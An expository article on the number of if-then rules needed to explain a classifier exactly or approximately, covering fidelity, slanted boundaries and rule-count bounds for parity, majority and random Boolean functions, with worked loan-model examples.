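# How many rules it takes to explain a classifier exactly

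## Rules, rule lists and what an exact explanation requires

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed set. A credit model, for example, returns "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. The labels are called classes, and the items in the description, such as the applicant's age and the size of the loan, are called features. Engineers usually train classifiers on data, and the result is often a neural network or several hundred small decision trees whose votes are combined. Nobody can read either of these like a written policy.

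A long-standing way to explain a classifier is to restate it as if-then rules, which people can check against a case and dispute if they look wrong. A few rules will often match a classifier on most inputs, but matching it on all of them takes more rules for every region where the classifier departs from the simple description. How many more depends on the features, the data and the error allowed, and for some classifiers no finite number is enough.

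### Rules, sets, lists and trees

A rule is a conjunction of conditions on the features, followed by a class: "if the loan is over 40,000 and the credit history is under 2 years, refuse". A rule fires on an input when the input meets all its conditions.

Rules are commonly combined into a rule set or a rule list. A rule set is an unordered collection of rules for one class, and an input gets that class if any rule fires. Logicians call such a formula a disjunctive normal form, or DNF. A rule list is ordered, and the first rule that fires determines the output. Rivest (1987) introduced rule lists in *Learning Decision Lists* as sequences of pairs, each containing a conjunction and an output value. The last conjunction is always true, so the last pair is a default rule that applies when no earlier rule fires. Rivest suggested reading a rule list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the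 exceptions listed first.

Ordering rules can reduce the number of conditions they need. One of Rivest's examples uses yes/no features: if $x_1$ then 0; if $x_2$ then 1; if $x_3$ then 1; otherwise 0. Every rule before the default has a single condition. An unordered set for the same function needs "$x_2$ and not $x_1$" and "$x_3$ and not $x_1$", because the exception must appear in each rule it limits. Any set can be turned into a list by writing its rules in any order and adding a default for the other class, so the shortest list is at most one rule longer than the shortest set.

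A decision tree is a branching series of tests that starts at a root and ends at leaves, each of which assigns a class. Every path from root to leaf is a rule whose conditions are the test results along the way, so Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, count a tree's rules by counting its leaves. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) points out that a rule list is a lopsided tree in which at least one of the two branches from each test leads directly to a class.

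### A loan model with three exceptions, then four

Consider a fictional bank whose model sees three features: the applicant's age (18 to 90), the length of the applicant's credit history (0 to 72 years) and the loan requested (1,000 to 50,000, in whole thousands). That makes 73 × 73 × 50 = 266,450 possible inputs. The model approves about 90% of them. It refuses in three separate regions, and this list reproduces it exactly:

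1. If the loan is over 40,000 and the credit history is under 2 years, refuse.
2. If the loan is 2,000 or less and the applicant is 70 or older, refuse.
3. If the applicant is under 25 and the credit history is 10 years or longer, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The second rule looks odd deliberately. Trained models pick up patterns that no loan officer would write down, and an exact explanation has to include them.

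A rule built from limits on single features covers a box in the space of inputs. Any box that reaches into two of the refusal regions also contains some applicants whom the model approves. For instance, a box that contains both a newcomer asking for 45,000 and a 75-year-old asking for 1,000 also contains the same newcomer asking for 10,000, who gets the loan. So if the default approves and every exception refuses, each of the three regions needs its own exception, and the list has four rules, including the default.

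Suppose the bank retrains the model, and the new version also refuses applicants in their forties with under 5 years of credit history who ask for 20,000 to 30,000. This region touches none of the others, so the list needs another exception and grows to five rules. The new rule has five conditions (two limits on age, two on the amount, one on the history) and corrects 550 inputs, about 0.2% of the total, while the first three exceptions together corrected 26,576.

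One tree for the original model starts by testing whether age is under 25. It has nine leaves, compared with the list's four rules, partly because it has to test for large loans to newcomers on both sides of the age split. One of its paths tests for age under 25, history under 10 years, a loan over 40,000 and history under 2 years, then refuses. The last two conditions are enough for a refusal, so the first two are unnecessary. Rules read off a tree are exact, but they can include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on.

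### Fidelity, precision and coverage

A global explanation is meant to hold for the whole model, as the five-rule list does, while a local explanation is meant to hold only near one input or only where its own conditions are met. Rule 1 alone is a local explanation when it is given to a refused newcomer. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) likewise describes a local rule without counterexamples as one clause of a global rule set.

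Interpreting a rule outside its list takes more care. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) notes that a later rule applies only where all the earlier conditions have failed. In the loan list, the default rule on its own would mean "approve everyone".

Fidelity measures agreement between an explanation and the model. (Accuracy is a different matter: it compares a model with the truth, and an explanation of a bad model should reproduce the model's mistakes.) *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives two versions of the definition, one counting agreements on a given set of examples and the other taking the probability of agreement under a stated distribution $D$:

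$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,E(x) = M(x)\,]$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $M$ the model. Researchers often apply this to a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the one they want to explain. The crudest surrogate for the retrained loan model is "approve everyone". If all 266,450 inputs are equally likely, its fidelity is 89.8%. With the first three exceptions added, fidelity reaches 99.8%, and the fourth brings it to 100%.

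A single rule can also be measured by its coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those inputs for which the model predicts the rule's class. Rule 1 covers 0.5% of the possible inputs with a precision of 100%. If we remove its condition on credit history, leaving "if the loan is over 40,000, refuse", coverage rises to 20% and precision falls to 11%.

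Many published rules are deliberately inexact in this sense. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that searches for a local rule whose precision is, with high probability, at least a chosen threshold. The paper sets this threshold at 0.95, which allows the model to disagree with the rule on up to one in twenty of the cases the rule covers. For a model of 400 boosted trees trained on Lending Club loans, one such rule was that a FICO credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan. The paper adds that its example rules describe only part of the input space.

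### Exact on which inputs?

*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) defines exact agreement as $R(x) = M(x)$ for every $x$ in a universe $U$, where $R$ is the rule-based explainer and $M$ is the black box model. Whether an explanation is exact therefore depends on $U$, which could contain every combination of feature values, only the combinations that can occur, or only the cases on file. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) formalize all three versions in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, and the differences are large even in the loan example.

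Rule 3 refuses applicants under 25 with at least ten years of credit history. If nobody can borrow before 18, no such applicants exist, because credit history cannot exceed age minus 18. This limit rules out nearly half the inputs and leaves 135,050. On those, the third exception corrects nothing, so the retrained model needs four rules instead of five. The fidelity of "approve everyone" also rises from 89.8% to 96.6%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

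Next, suppose the bank's file holds 600 past applications. The only applicants refused were newcomers asking for more than 40,000, and nobody with a longer history asked for that much. Two rules now match the model on every recorded case, and the exception needs only one condition: if the loan is over 40,000, refuse. This is the same rule that has 11% precision over all possible inputs, but its precision on the file is 100%.

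| Domain | Exceptions | Rules, with default | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Every realistic input | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| The 600 recorded cases | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Shrinking the domain never lengthens the shortest exact list, because a list that is correct on the whole domain is also correct on any part of it. It can also shorten individual rules. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat impossible combinations as inputs for which the answer does not matter. They trained a decision tree on 6,945 head-injury patients and examined one favourable prediction. The tree path had five conditions, and four of them were enough to guarantee the prediction. Given that a patient belongs to exactly one age band, three conditions were enough, because "in band 1" could replace "not in band 6 and not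 in band 7".

The same knowledge can greatly increase the number of candidate reasons for a single decision. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, the model uses only one feature, which is "yes" exactly when enough of the others are. If there are 20 others and at least ten must be "yes", a case where every feature is "yes" has 184,756 ten-condition reasons, all valid on realistic inputs, in addition to the one-condition reason based on the feature the model uses.

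Rules are quickest to check on recorded data. According to Cooper and Amgoud, testing whether one rule holds throughout a dataset takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. Testing it over the whole input space is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, rules that hold throughout a dataset can contradict each other on inputs outside it. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, "it milks its young, so it is a mammal" and "it lays eggs, so it is not" can both be flawless on a dataset of mice and eagles, but they contradict each other on the platypus, which does both.

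This also happens with real data. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain one high-risk prediction with a rule that has two conditions, a low external risk estimate and a high share of available credit in use. All 700 people in the data who meet both conditions, 7.1% of the total, got the same prediction. Chen and colleagues call such a rule "globally consistent", meaning that no recorded case contradicts it.

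Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, call a rule "globally consistent" if it holds on every possible input. They generated rules for 10,000 people in the Adult dataset, a standard collection for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, and tested whether the rules were globally consistent. Of the rules from a method that consults only the database, 97.4% failed, as did about 87% of the rules from the Anchors method. The test holds the rule's features fixed and searches for values of the other features that flip the model's output, so each failure comes with a counterexample. Some counterexamples may describe people who could not exist (Geng and colleagues list realistic feature distributions among the open problems), so the failure rate on realistic inputs could be lower. Still, the person who wants an explanation is usually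 a new applicant, and a rule checked only against past applicants may not hold for that person.

### Four ways to measure size

The number of rules is the usual measure, but it doesn't show how long each rule is. The five-rule loan list has 11 conditions in total, nearly half of them in one rule. Conditions per rule can also grow as the number of rules shrinks. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) found that DefragTrees, a method that merges neighbouring regions to reduce the number of rules, produced rules of eight or more conditions on seven of twelve datasets.

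A person trying to understand one decision may care more about how many rules they have to read for it. Guidotti and colleagues separate global size, the number of rules in the model, from local size, the number of conditions in the rule that applied. Local size works well for a tree but undercounts what a person has to read in a list. An applicant refused under rule 1 reads one rule, but an approved applicant gets the default, which has no conditions, and can confirm that it applied only by checking that all four exceptions failed.

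In practice, the default can decide most cases. On the test data of Antony and colleagues, the explicit rules learned by two established methods, IDS and RIPPER, covered on average only 35% and 31% of cases. The default decided the rest, and the only explanation for those decisions is that no explicit rule applied.

### Long, incompressible, unusable

People often mix up three claims when they argue about rule explanations. One is that the exact rule list is long. This claim is about a particular model, domain and kind of condition, and one can settle it by counting or by proof.

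A long rule list does not prove the much stronger claim that the model has no short explanation of any kind, including a formula or a program. Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever monthly income exceeds three times the repayment, and both amounts can take any value. No finite list of rules that set separate limits on income and repayment can reproduce this policy exactly, because its boundary is slanted, even though the policy can be stated in half a sentence.

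The last claim is that people cannot use the explanation they are given. Whether they can depends on who they are and what they need it for, and only studies of readers can test this. An applicant may be able to use a list of 500 rules if the first rule decided the case, but may not understand a list of five if they don't know what "revolving burden" means.

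## Why a slanted or curved boundary never runs out of exceptions

Suppose a bank's model uses only an applicant's age and approves anyone from 25 to 70. Its answer changes twice as age increases. If the default is "approve", an exact list needs two exceptions, one for applicants under 25 and one for those over 70, but if the default is "refuse", it needs only one rule, which approves applicants from 25 to 70.

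If a model's class changes $c$ times along one numeric feature, matching it takes at least $c/2$ rules besides the default. Each rule covers an interval, which has two ends. Between neighboring ends of these intervals, every input meets the conditions of the same rules, so the same rule fires first and the class stays the same. Each rule therefore adds at most two points where the class can change. The bound holds for both ordered lists and unordered sets.

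A small model can have a very large $c$. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, builds one by feeding the output of a simple function into another copy of it. Three network nodes can compute a "tent", a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. A second copy turns one tent into two, a third makes four, and so on. If the class is "yes" whenever the final output is at least 1/2, $n$ copies produce $2^n$ changes. Twenty copies use 60 nodes and produce 1,048,576 changes, so an exact list needs 524,288 rules. Allowing some errors doesn't shorten the list much here. By one of Telgarsky's lemmas, a list of 50,000 rules is wrong throughout at least 40% of the stretches between changes.

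That list is absurdly long, but it is finite. With two features, even a very plain model can have no finite list at all.

### Boxes against a diagonal

With $d$ numeric features, each rule covers a box with at most $2d$ flat faces, each perpendicular to one feature's axis. The class that a list of such rules assigns can change only at these faces, because two inputs that lie in exactly the same boxes trigger the same rule.

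A finite number of such faces can't cover a slanted or curved boundary, so some point on the boundary lies on none of them. The list gives every input close enough to that point the same class, but the model gives different classes on the two sides of the boundary, so the list is wrong on a whole patch of inputs. Another exception can correct part of the patch, but a smaller patch remains, and the same argument applies to it. This limit also applies to current methods such as *CFIRE* (2025), which describes each class by a finite union of boxes.

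How quickly the patches shrink is easiest to see on a square. Let $x$ and $y$ both run from 0 to 1, and let the model answer "yes" when $x + y$ exceeds 1. The boundary is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. Take "no" as the default and add $k$ rules of the form

$$\text{if } x > \tfrac{i}{k+1} \text{ and } y > 1 - \tfrac{i}{k+1}, \text{ then yes} \qquad (i = 1, \dots, k).$$

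Each rule covers a box with its lower left corner on the diagonal and its upper right corner at $(1, 1)$. Together the boxes form a staircase inside the "yes" region. Between the staircase and the diagonal lie $k+1$ small triangles where the list wrongly answers "no". Each has two sides of length $1/(k+1)$, so the total error is

$$(k+1) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k+1}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2(k+1)}.$$

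An error of 1% takes 49 rules, and 0.1% takes 499. No finite $k$ brings it to zero.

Moving the steps around doesn't reduce the error. Wherever the corners sit on the diagonal, the widths of the triangles add up to 1, and the error is half the sum of their squares, which is smallest when the widths are equal. The same staircase appears in multiobjective optimization, where researchers score a set of candidate solutions by the area beneath it. Emmerich (2026) proves in *The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* that only equal spacing maximizes this area.

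Letting the boxes extend slightly over the line reduces the error, because errors on one side can offset errors on the other. If the staircase crosses back and forth over the diagonal, $k$ rules leave an error of $1/(2(2k+1))$, so reaching a given error takes roughly half as many rules.

A similar calculation gives a lower bound on the error of any list, including ordered lists that mix "yes" and "no" rules. The edges of $m$ boxes lie on at most $4m$ horizontal and vertical lines, which cut the diagonal into at most $4m+1$ pieces. Each piece is the diagonal of a smaller square. No edge passes through the inside of that square, so the list assigns one class to all of it and is wrong on half. The total error is therefore at least $1/(2(4m+1))$.

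| Error allowed | Boxes inside the "yes" region | Boxes that may cross the line | Minimum for any list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 49 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 499 | 250 | 125 |
| 0 | no finite number | no finite number | no finite number |

The counts leave out the default rule. Better placement might reduce them by a factor of four at most. In every column, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rules.

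Real features usually take a finite number of values, and then an exact list does exist. For the bank that approves a loan when monthly income exceeds three times the repayment, suppose both amounts are in whole dollars and repayments range from 1 to 2,000. An exact unordered rule set then needs 2,000 rules, such as "if the repayment is at most 700 and the income is over 2,100, approve". An applicant with a repayment of 700 and an income of 2,101 just passes, and so does one with 701 and 2,104. Any box that contains both also contains an applicant with 701 and 2,101, whom the bank refuses, so each borderline applicant needs a separate rule. If the bank counts in cents, the set grows to 200,000 rules, although the policy is the same.

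### More features

The count grows much faster when the boundary slants across more features. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when $x_1 + \dots + x_d$ exceeds some constant $c$, with every feature between 0 and 1, and we cover the "yes" region with boxes that stay inside it. The plane where the features add up to $c + \delta$ is parallel to the boundary and lies just inside the region.

Take any box and its lowest corner. The corner's coordinates add up to at least $c$. If a point of the box lies on the parallel plane, its coordinates add up to $c + \delta$ and none is smaller than the corner's, so none can exceed the corner's by more than $\delta$. The box therefore covers only a small patch of the plane, at most about $\delta$ wide in every direction, with a size of order $\delta^{d-1}$. The part of the plane inside the cube has a roughly fixed size, so covering even half of it takes on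 the order of $(1/\delta)^{d-1}$ boxes. With too few boxes, at least half of every parallel plane between this one and the boundary also stays uncovered, which makes the error at least of order $\delta$. Hence

$$\text{number of rules} \;\gtrsim\; \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^{d-1}.$$

This drops constants, which depend on $d$ and on where the boundary lies. The patch argument comes from *Approximating Convex Hulls via Range Queries* (Schibler, Xue and Zhu, 2026), which studies the different problem of reconstructing an unknown convex shape by testing whether chosen boxes contain any of its points. The smallest error an algorithm can guarantee there with $q$ boxes is of order $q^{-1/(d-1)}$, which has the same exponent as the trade-off here.

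With three features and the answer "yes" when $x + y + z$ exceeds 2, an evenly spaced grid of corners with 50 steps gives 1,176 rules and an error just under 1% of all inputs. A grid with 500 steps gives 124,251 rules and an error just under 0.1%. The corresponding counts for two features were 49 and 499. Another arrangement may need somewhat fewer rules for the same error, since Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues (2021) found in *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* that even grids are not always best in three dimensions. But no arrangement of boxes inside the region can improve the exponent.

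If a slanted boundary combines ten features, cutting the error to a tenth would multiply the count by about a billion. But $d$ counts only the features that the boundary combines, which are often fewer than all the features in the model. If a model has forty features but its only slanted boundary compares income with repayment, the count grows like $1/\text{error}$. The derivation assumes an unordered set of boxes inside the "yes" region. For ordered lists with three or more features, applying the squares argument to two features at a time still rules out an exact list, but it guarantees only that the count grows at least in proportion to $1/\text{error}$.

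### Allowing a slanted condition

If we allow "$x + y$ exceeds 1" as a condition, one rule is exact. The list of rules is infinite because each condition can use only one feature.

People who build decision trees have known this for decades. In 1994, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg described the "staircase-like structure" that ordinary trees need at a slanted boundary in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. They also presented OC1, a program whose tests can compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. On 4,192 faint objects in astronomical images, each with 14 measurements, OC1 separated stars from galaxies using trees with an average of 13 leaves. C4.5, a standard program that tests one feature at a time, needed 78 leaves and was slightly less accurate. Part of that gap comes from other differences between the programs, since OC1 needed only 29 leaves when restricted to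 single-feature tests.

Murthy and colleagues point out in a footnote that a tree with fewer leaves may still hold more information if its tests are more complex. A slanted test on 14 measurements can involve 14 weights and a threshold, so a tree with 13 leaves, which has 12 tests, can contain up to 180 numbers. A C4.5 tree with 78 leaves has 77 tests, each naming one feature and one threshold, for a total of 154 items.

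How easily a person can understand a weighted sum depends on what it adds up. "Income exceeds three times the repayment" is easy to understand. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses slanted conditions to plan bridge maintenance, where the weighted sum resembles a condition index that engineers already use. A sum of 14 image measurements doesn't correspond to anything familiar. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes slanted trees as hard to interpret on most datasets for this reason, and notes that the boundary can at least be drawn if each condition is limited to two features.

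Bobek and Nalepa (2023) make a similar compromise in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*. They compared three methods that explain single decisions with box-shaped rules (LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors), and all three gave overcomplicated explanations where the model's boundary was a straight line. Their own method allows simple slanted conditions and plots them in two dimensions. They are much less keen on unrestricted slanted conditions. An earlier project rewrote a neural network as a tree of linear inequalities, and they say the result was in practice "yet another black-box model".

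With slanted conditions, approximating a curved boundary more closely takes a longer rule rather than more rules. For example, one rule can approximate a disc of radius 1 from outside by listing the sides of a regular polygon as slanted conditions. Keeping every point of the polygon within 0.01 of the disc takes 23 conditions, and within 0.0001 takes 223. In $d$ dimensions, *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) shows that on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$ slanted conditions are enough to describe any convex region of moderate size to within a distance $\varepsilon$. This is far fewer than the number of boxes, but it still grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

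The condition "$x^2 + y^2$ is less than 1" would describe the disc exactly. But if the condition "the network outputs yes" were also allowed, every model would have an exact list of one rule and a default, which would explain nothing. So a rule count means little without the list of allowed conditions.

Slanted conditions also don't help with a model whose output changes many times along a straight line. However many slanted conditions a rule combines, it covers at most one unbroken stretch of any straight line, so the $c/2$ bound applies along every line through the input space. Telgarsky's main theorem also covers trees with slanted tests. It describes a network of 93 nodes whose output differs from that of any weighted sum of such trees by at least 1/64, averaged over the inputs, even if the trees have 134 million nodes in total.

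### Where the inputs lie

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, turn the dependence on conditions into a general theorem. They fix a family of simple conditions, such as single-feature thresholds, and study how deep a decision tree made of them must be to approximate a given model. The answer has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Provided the family isn't too flexible (technically, its VC dimension must be finite), they prove that there are only three cases:

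1. For some distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the model.
2. Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no bound on their depth follows from the accuracy alone.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy short of perfection.

The paper's example is a disc. If the conditions are thresholds on $x$ alone, the disc falls in the first case, because two points that differ only in $y$ always satisfy the same conditions. If arbitrary slanted conditions are allowed, it falls in the second. It moves to the third if no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disc.

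The diagonal with single-feature thresholds belongs to the second case, as the 49-rule staircase shows. Its rules agree with the model on 99% of the square when inputs are spread evenly. But if every input has a sum between 0.99 and 1.01, as might happen when applicants learn where the threshold is and aim for it, the same rules agree with the model on only about 62% of inputs, where guessing would give 50%. The fidelity of a list of any length falls in the same way if the inputs crowd close enough to the line.

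The 49 rules are wrong only on inputs whose sums are above 1 and at most 1.02. If no input ever falls in that range, the list is exact. A slanted boundary therefore causes endless exceptions only where inputs can come arbitrarily close to it.

### A rule for every input

Methods such as Anchors can still return a sensible rule for almost any input to almost any model. In *The Shape of Explanations*, Mullins (2023) explains why using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness without measuring distance.

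Mullins starts with a space of inputs, a shape for the rules (open boxes, for example) and a measure of coverage. Every input must lie in some rule, and wherever two rules overlap, each point in the overlap must lie in a rule that fits inside it. A model counts as explainable if every input, apart from edge cases, lies in a rule where the model gives every input the same class. The edge cases must have zero coverage and be negligible in a topological sense, as the points on a boundary line are.

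By the main theorem, a model is explainable in this sense exactly when each class is an open set plus edge cases. An open set is any region that rules of the chosen shape can fill, even if it takes infinitely many. The model on the square meets this condition because every point off the diagonal has room around it for a box. If several models meet the condition, so does a majority vote among them. A model that outputs 1 for rational numbers and 0 for irrational ones fails, since every interval contains both kinds. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers in actual use meet the condition.

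Mullins also shows that the choice of shape hardly matters for this test. Boxes, discs and polygons with slanted sides all produce the same open sets, so they make the same models explainable. But the model on the square needs one rule if slanted sides are allowed and infinitely many if they aren't. This can happen because the theorem guarantees a rule for each input but doesn't limit how many different rules it takes to cover them all.

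Large rules don't guarantee a short list either. Consider the input $(0.5, 0.51)$, which is close to the diagonal. The rule "if $x$ is over 0.495 and $y$ is over 0.505, then yes" covers it, along with nearly a quarter of the square, and is never wrong. By the usual measures this is an excellent local explanation. But the input $(0.52, 0.49)$ is equally close to the diagonal and falls outside the rule, so it needs a different one, and the same thing happens all along the line. In an earlier paper, *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (2019), Mullins ranked models by how much a rule at each point could cover. The binary linear classifier, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary, ranked highest. Yet no finite list of boxes can reproduce that boundary unless it lines up with an axis.

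## Exact and approximate rule counts for yes/no features

If every feature is a yes/no question, an exact rule set always exists. With $n$ features there are only $2^n$ possible inputs, so in the worst case we can write one rule for each input in the "yes" class.

We never need more than half that many. Pair up the inputs that differ only in the last feature. If both members of a pair belong to the "yes" class, one rule that ignores the last feature covers them both. If only one does, it gets its own rule. Each pair needs at most one rule and there are $2^{n-1}$ pairs, so 20 features never take more than 524,288 rules. (This count and those below are for unordered rule sets for the "yes" class, without the default, until ordered lists come up.)

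### Parity and majority

Parity, which answers "yes" when an odd number of features are "yes", needs all of those rules. If a rule leaves out a feature, flipping that feature in any input the rule covers gives another input it also covers. The flip changes the number of yeses by one, so the correct answer changes too. A rule that is never wrong must therefore mention all $n$ features, which means it covers only one input. Half of the $2^n$ inputs have an odd number of yeses, so parity needs $2^{n-1}$ rules.

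*Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013) credits this result to Lupanov (1961). *Separating Circuits* (2021) uses it as the starting point for bounds on deeper circuits. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that rules with fewer than $n$ conditions cannot compute parity exactly.

Majority is a much more natural function for a classifier than parity. Suppose a bank runs 21 checks on each applicant and approves anyone who passes more than half. The smallest sets of checks that guarantee approval when passed contain exactly 11 checks. There are 352,716 such sets, and each gives a correct rule of the form "if these 11 checks pass, approve".

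No smaller rule set works. Consider an applicant who passes exactly 11 checks, and a rule that approves this applicant. If the rule left out one of the 11, it would also approve someone who passes only the other ten, which is a mistake. So the rule must require all 11. It then can't apply to anyone who passes a different set of exactly 11, so every smallest winning combination needs its own rule. For odd $n$ the count is

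$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2},$$

which is 10 for five features and 352,716 for 21. Blais and Tan attribute this one to Quine (1954).

Majority also needs the most rules of any monotone function, meaning one where changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a "yes" answer into a "no". Many sensible scoring policies are monotone. Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013) explain why majority is the worst case in *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions*. A monotone function needs one rule for each minimal combination of "yes" features that guarantees a "yes" answer. None of these combinations contains another, and by a classical theorem of Sperner there can't be more of them than majority has. They also repeat Quine's argument that conditions of the form "this check fails" never help in an exact rule set for a monotone function. Deleting such a condition makes the rule cover more applicants,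 but each of them passes every check passed by someone the rule already approved, so the function approves them too.

### A function chosen at random

Now fill in the answers for all $2^n$ inputs by tossing a coin. By a theorem of Korshunov and Kuznetsov, which Blais and Tan quote, the smallest exact rule set for such a function has about

$$K \cdot \frac{2^n}{\log n \,\log\log n}$$

rules when $n$ is large, where $K$ lies between 1 and 1.54169 and the logarithms are to base 2. At $n = 20$ the formula gives 115,000 to 177,000, though 20 may be too small for it to be accurate.

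A random function needs far fewer rules than parity, even though it has no pattern. In parity, every "yes" input has only "no" inputs next to it, whereas in a random function about half of an input's neighbors share its answer, so some rules can cover several inputs. But Blais and Tan note that every rule for a random function needs at least $n - \log(3n)$ conditions. With 20 features, that means at least 15 conditions, so a rule covers at most 32 inputs.

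### Majority with errors allowed

Suppose the rule set may be wrong on a share $e$ of the $2^n$ inputs. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved in *Approximation by DNF* that, for any fixed $e$ between 0 and 1/2, majority needs at most $2^{c\sqrt n}$ rules, where the constant $c$ depends on $e$. This bound is the best possible, except for the value of $c$.

Random rules show why so few are enough. Suppose each rule tests ten features chosen at random and predicts yes if all ten are yes. An input with slightly more than half yeses is slightly more likely to meet each condition than one with slightly less than half, and requiring all ten compounds this advantage. Suppose we draw enough rules that an input with exactly half yeses has an even chance of meeting at least one. Inputs well above half will then almost certainly meet one, and inputs well below half probably won't. The number of yeses typically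 differs from half by order $\sqrt n$, so rules with order $\sqrt n$ conditions are long enough to separate the two sides.

With 101 features, an exact rule set for majority has about $2 \times 10^{29}$ rules. A set of about 1,200 random rules, each with ten conditions, agrees with majority on 74% of inputs on average. With 20 conditions per rule, agreement rises to 86%, but the set needs about 7.7 million rules.

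Almost all of these savings come from letting the rules approve people the model refuses. A rule with ten conditions approves some applicants who pass only ten checks out of 101. If the rules must never approve anyone the model refuses, every rule must require at least 51 passes, so it covers at most one input in $2^{51}$. Adding up the most that each rule can cover shows that 90% agreement then takes at least $9 \times 10^{14}$ rules. The true number is much larger for large $n$, since Blais and colleagues proved a lower bound of $2^{n - O(\sqrt n \log n)}$ at 10% error.

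Some monotone functions are harder to approximate than majority. O'Donnell and Wimmer also construct one that needs $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$ rules even at 1% error, where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". Quine's argument about negative conditions fails for approximation. Blais and colleagues found monotone functions that can be approximated with on the order of $n$ rules if the rules may use conditions like "this check fails", but that need on the order of $n^2$ rules at the same error without such conditions.

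### Parity with errors allowed

Blais and Tan found a rule set that approximates parity well. This is surprising because changing any one feature changes the answer, which suggests that no short rule set could approximate it.

If 20 features are split into two groups of ten, an odd total number of yeses means that exactly one group has an even number. A rule set can use one rule for each way of filling in either group with an even number of yeses, which takes 512 + 512 = 1,024 rules with ten conditions each. Every odd input meets exactly one rule. When the total is even, either both groups are odd, so no rule fires and the answer is correct, or both are even, so two rules fire and the answer is wrong. The rule set is therefore wrong on half of the even inputs, or 25% of all inputs.

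Splitting the same features into halves a second way reduces the error. Together, the two splits divide the features into four groups of five. Each rule now fixes one half from each split, with an even number of yeses in both. Odd inputs still meet exactly one rule, but an even input is wrong only if its halves are even in both splits, which is true of a quarter of even inputs. The error falls to 12.5% of all inputs, and the number of rules rises to 32,768. A third split halves the error again.

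With $n$ features and error $e$, the construction takes $2^{(1-2e)n}$ rules when the features divide evenly into groups. It works only for errors of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. At 10% error and 20 features the formula gives 65,536 rules, an eighth of the exact count, but this construction can't produce a rule set with exactly that error.

A lower bound by Blais and Tan implies that a rule set that gets parity wrong on at most a share $e$ of inputs needs at least about $2^{(1-2e)n}/(4n)$ rules. This is far stronger than an older result by Boppana and Håstad, quoted in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020), that 1% error takes at least $2^{n/16}$ rules. Blais and Tan's proof starts by counting, for each input, how many features would change the answer if flipped, and averaging over all inputs. For parity the average is $n$. Amano proved that the average for a rule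 set is at most $w$ if no rule has more than $w$ conditions. Changing the answers on a share $e$ of inputs can lower the average by at most $2en$. So any rule set that approximates parity this closely has a rule with at least $(1-2e)n$ conditions, which is 16 of the 20 features at 10% error. Blais and Tan then use this to bound the number of rules.

### Almost every function

A random function saves much less when we allow errors. We can see this by counting rule sets. A rule requires "yes", requires "no" or says nothing about each feature, so there are $3^n$ possible rules and at most $3^{ns}$ rule sets with $s$ rules. Each of them approximates at most $2^{H(e)2^n}$ functions to within error $e$, where $H(e) = -e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e)$. But there are $2^{2^n}$ functions in total. Unless

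$$s \;\ge\; \frac{(1-H(e))\,2^n}{n \log 3},$$

there aren't enough rule sets to go round. Blais and Tan prove a bound of this form with a more careful version of the argument, and they also show that every function has an approximate rule set with on the order of $2^n/\log n$ rules. They leave open where between $2^n/n$ and $2^n/\log n$ the worst case lies.

The table compares the two for 20 features. The middle column uses a bound from Blais and Tan that is stronger than the $4n$ version when $n$ is this small, and the last column uses the counting argument.

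| Error allowed | Parity: rules in the construction | Parity: minimum for any rule set | Almost every function: more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 524,288 | 524,288 | 33,000 |
| 6.25% | 196,608 | 21,071 | 21,000 |
| 12.5% | 32,768 | 1,536 | 15,000 |
| 25% | 1,024 | 26 | 6,000 |

At 25% error, parity already needs fewer rules than almost every other function. At 12.5% error the table is inconclusive, but with 28 features the construction for parity uses 2.1 million rules, while almost every function needs more than 2.7 million. The gap grows quickly as features are added. With 100 features and 25% error, the construction for parity uses about $10^{15}$ rules, while almost every function needs more than about $10^{27}$.

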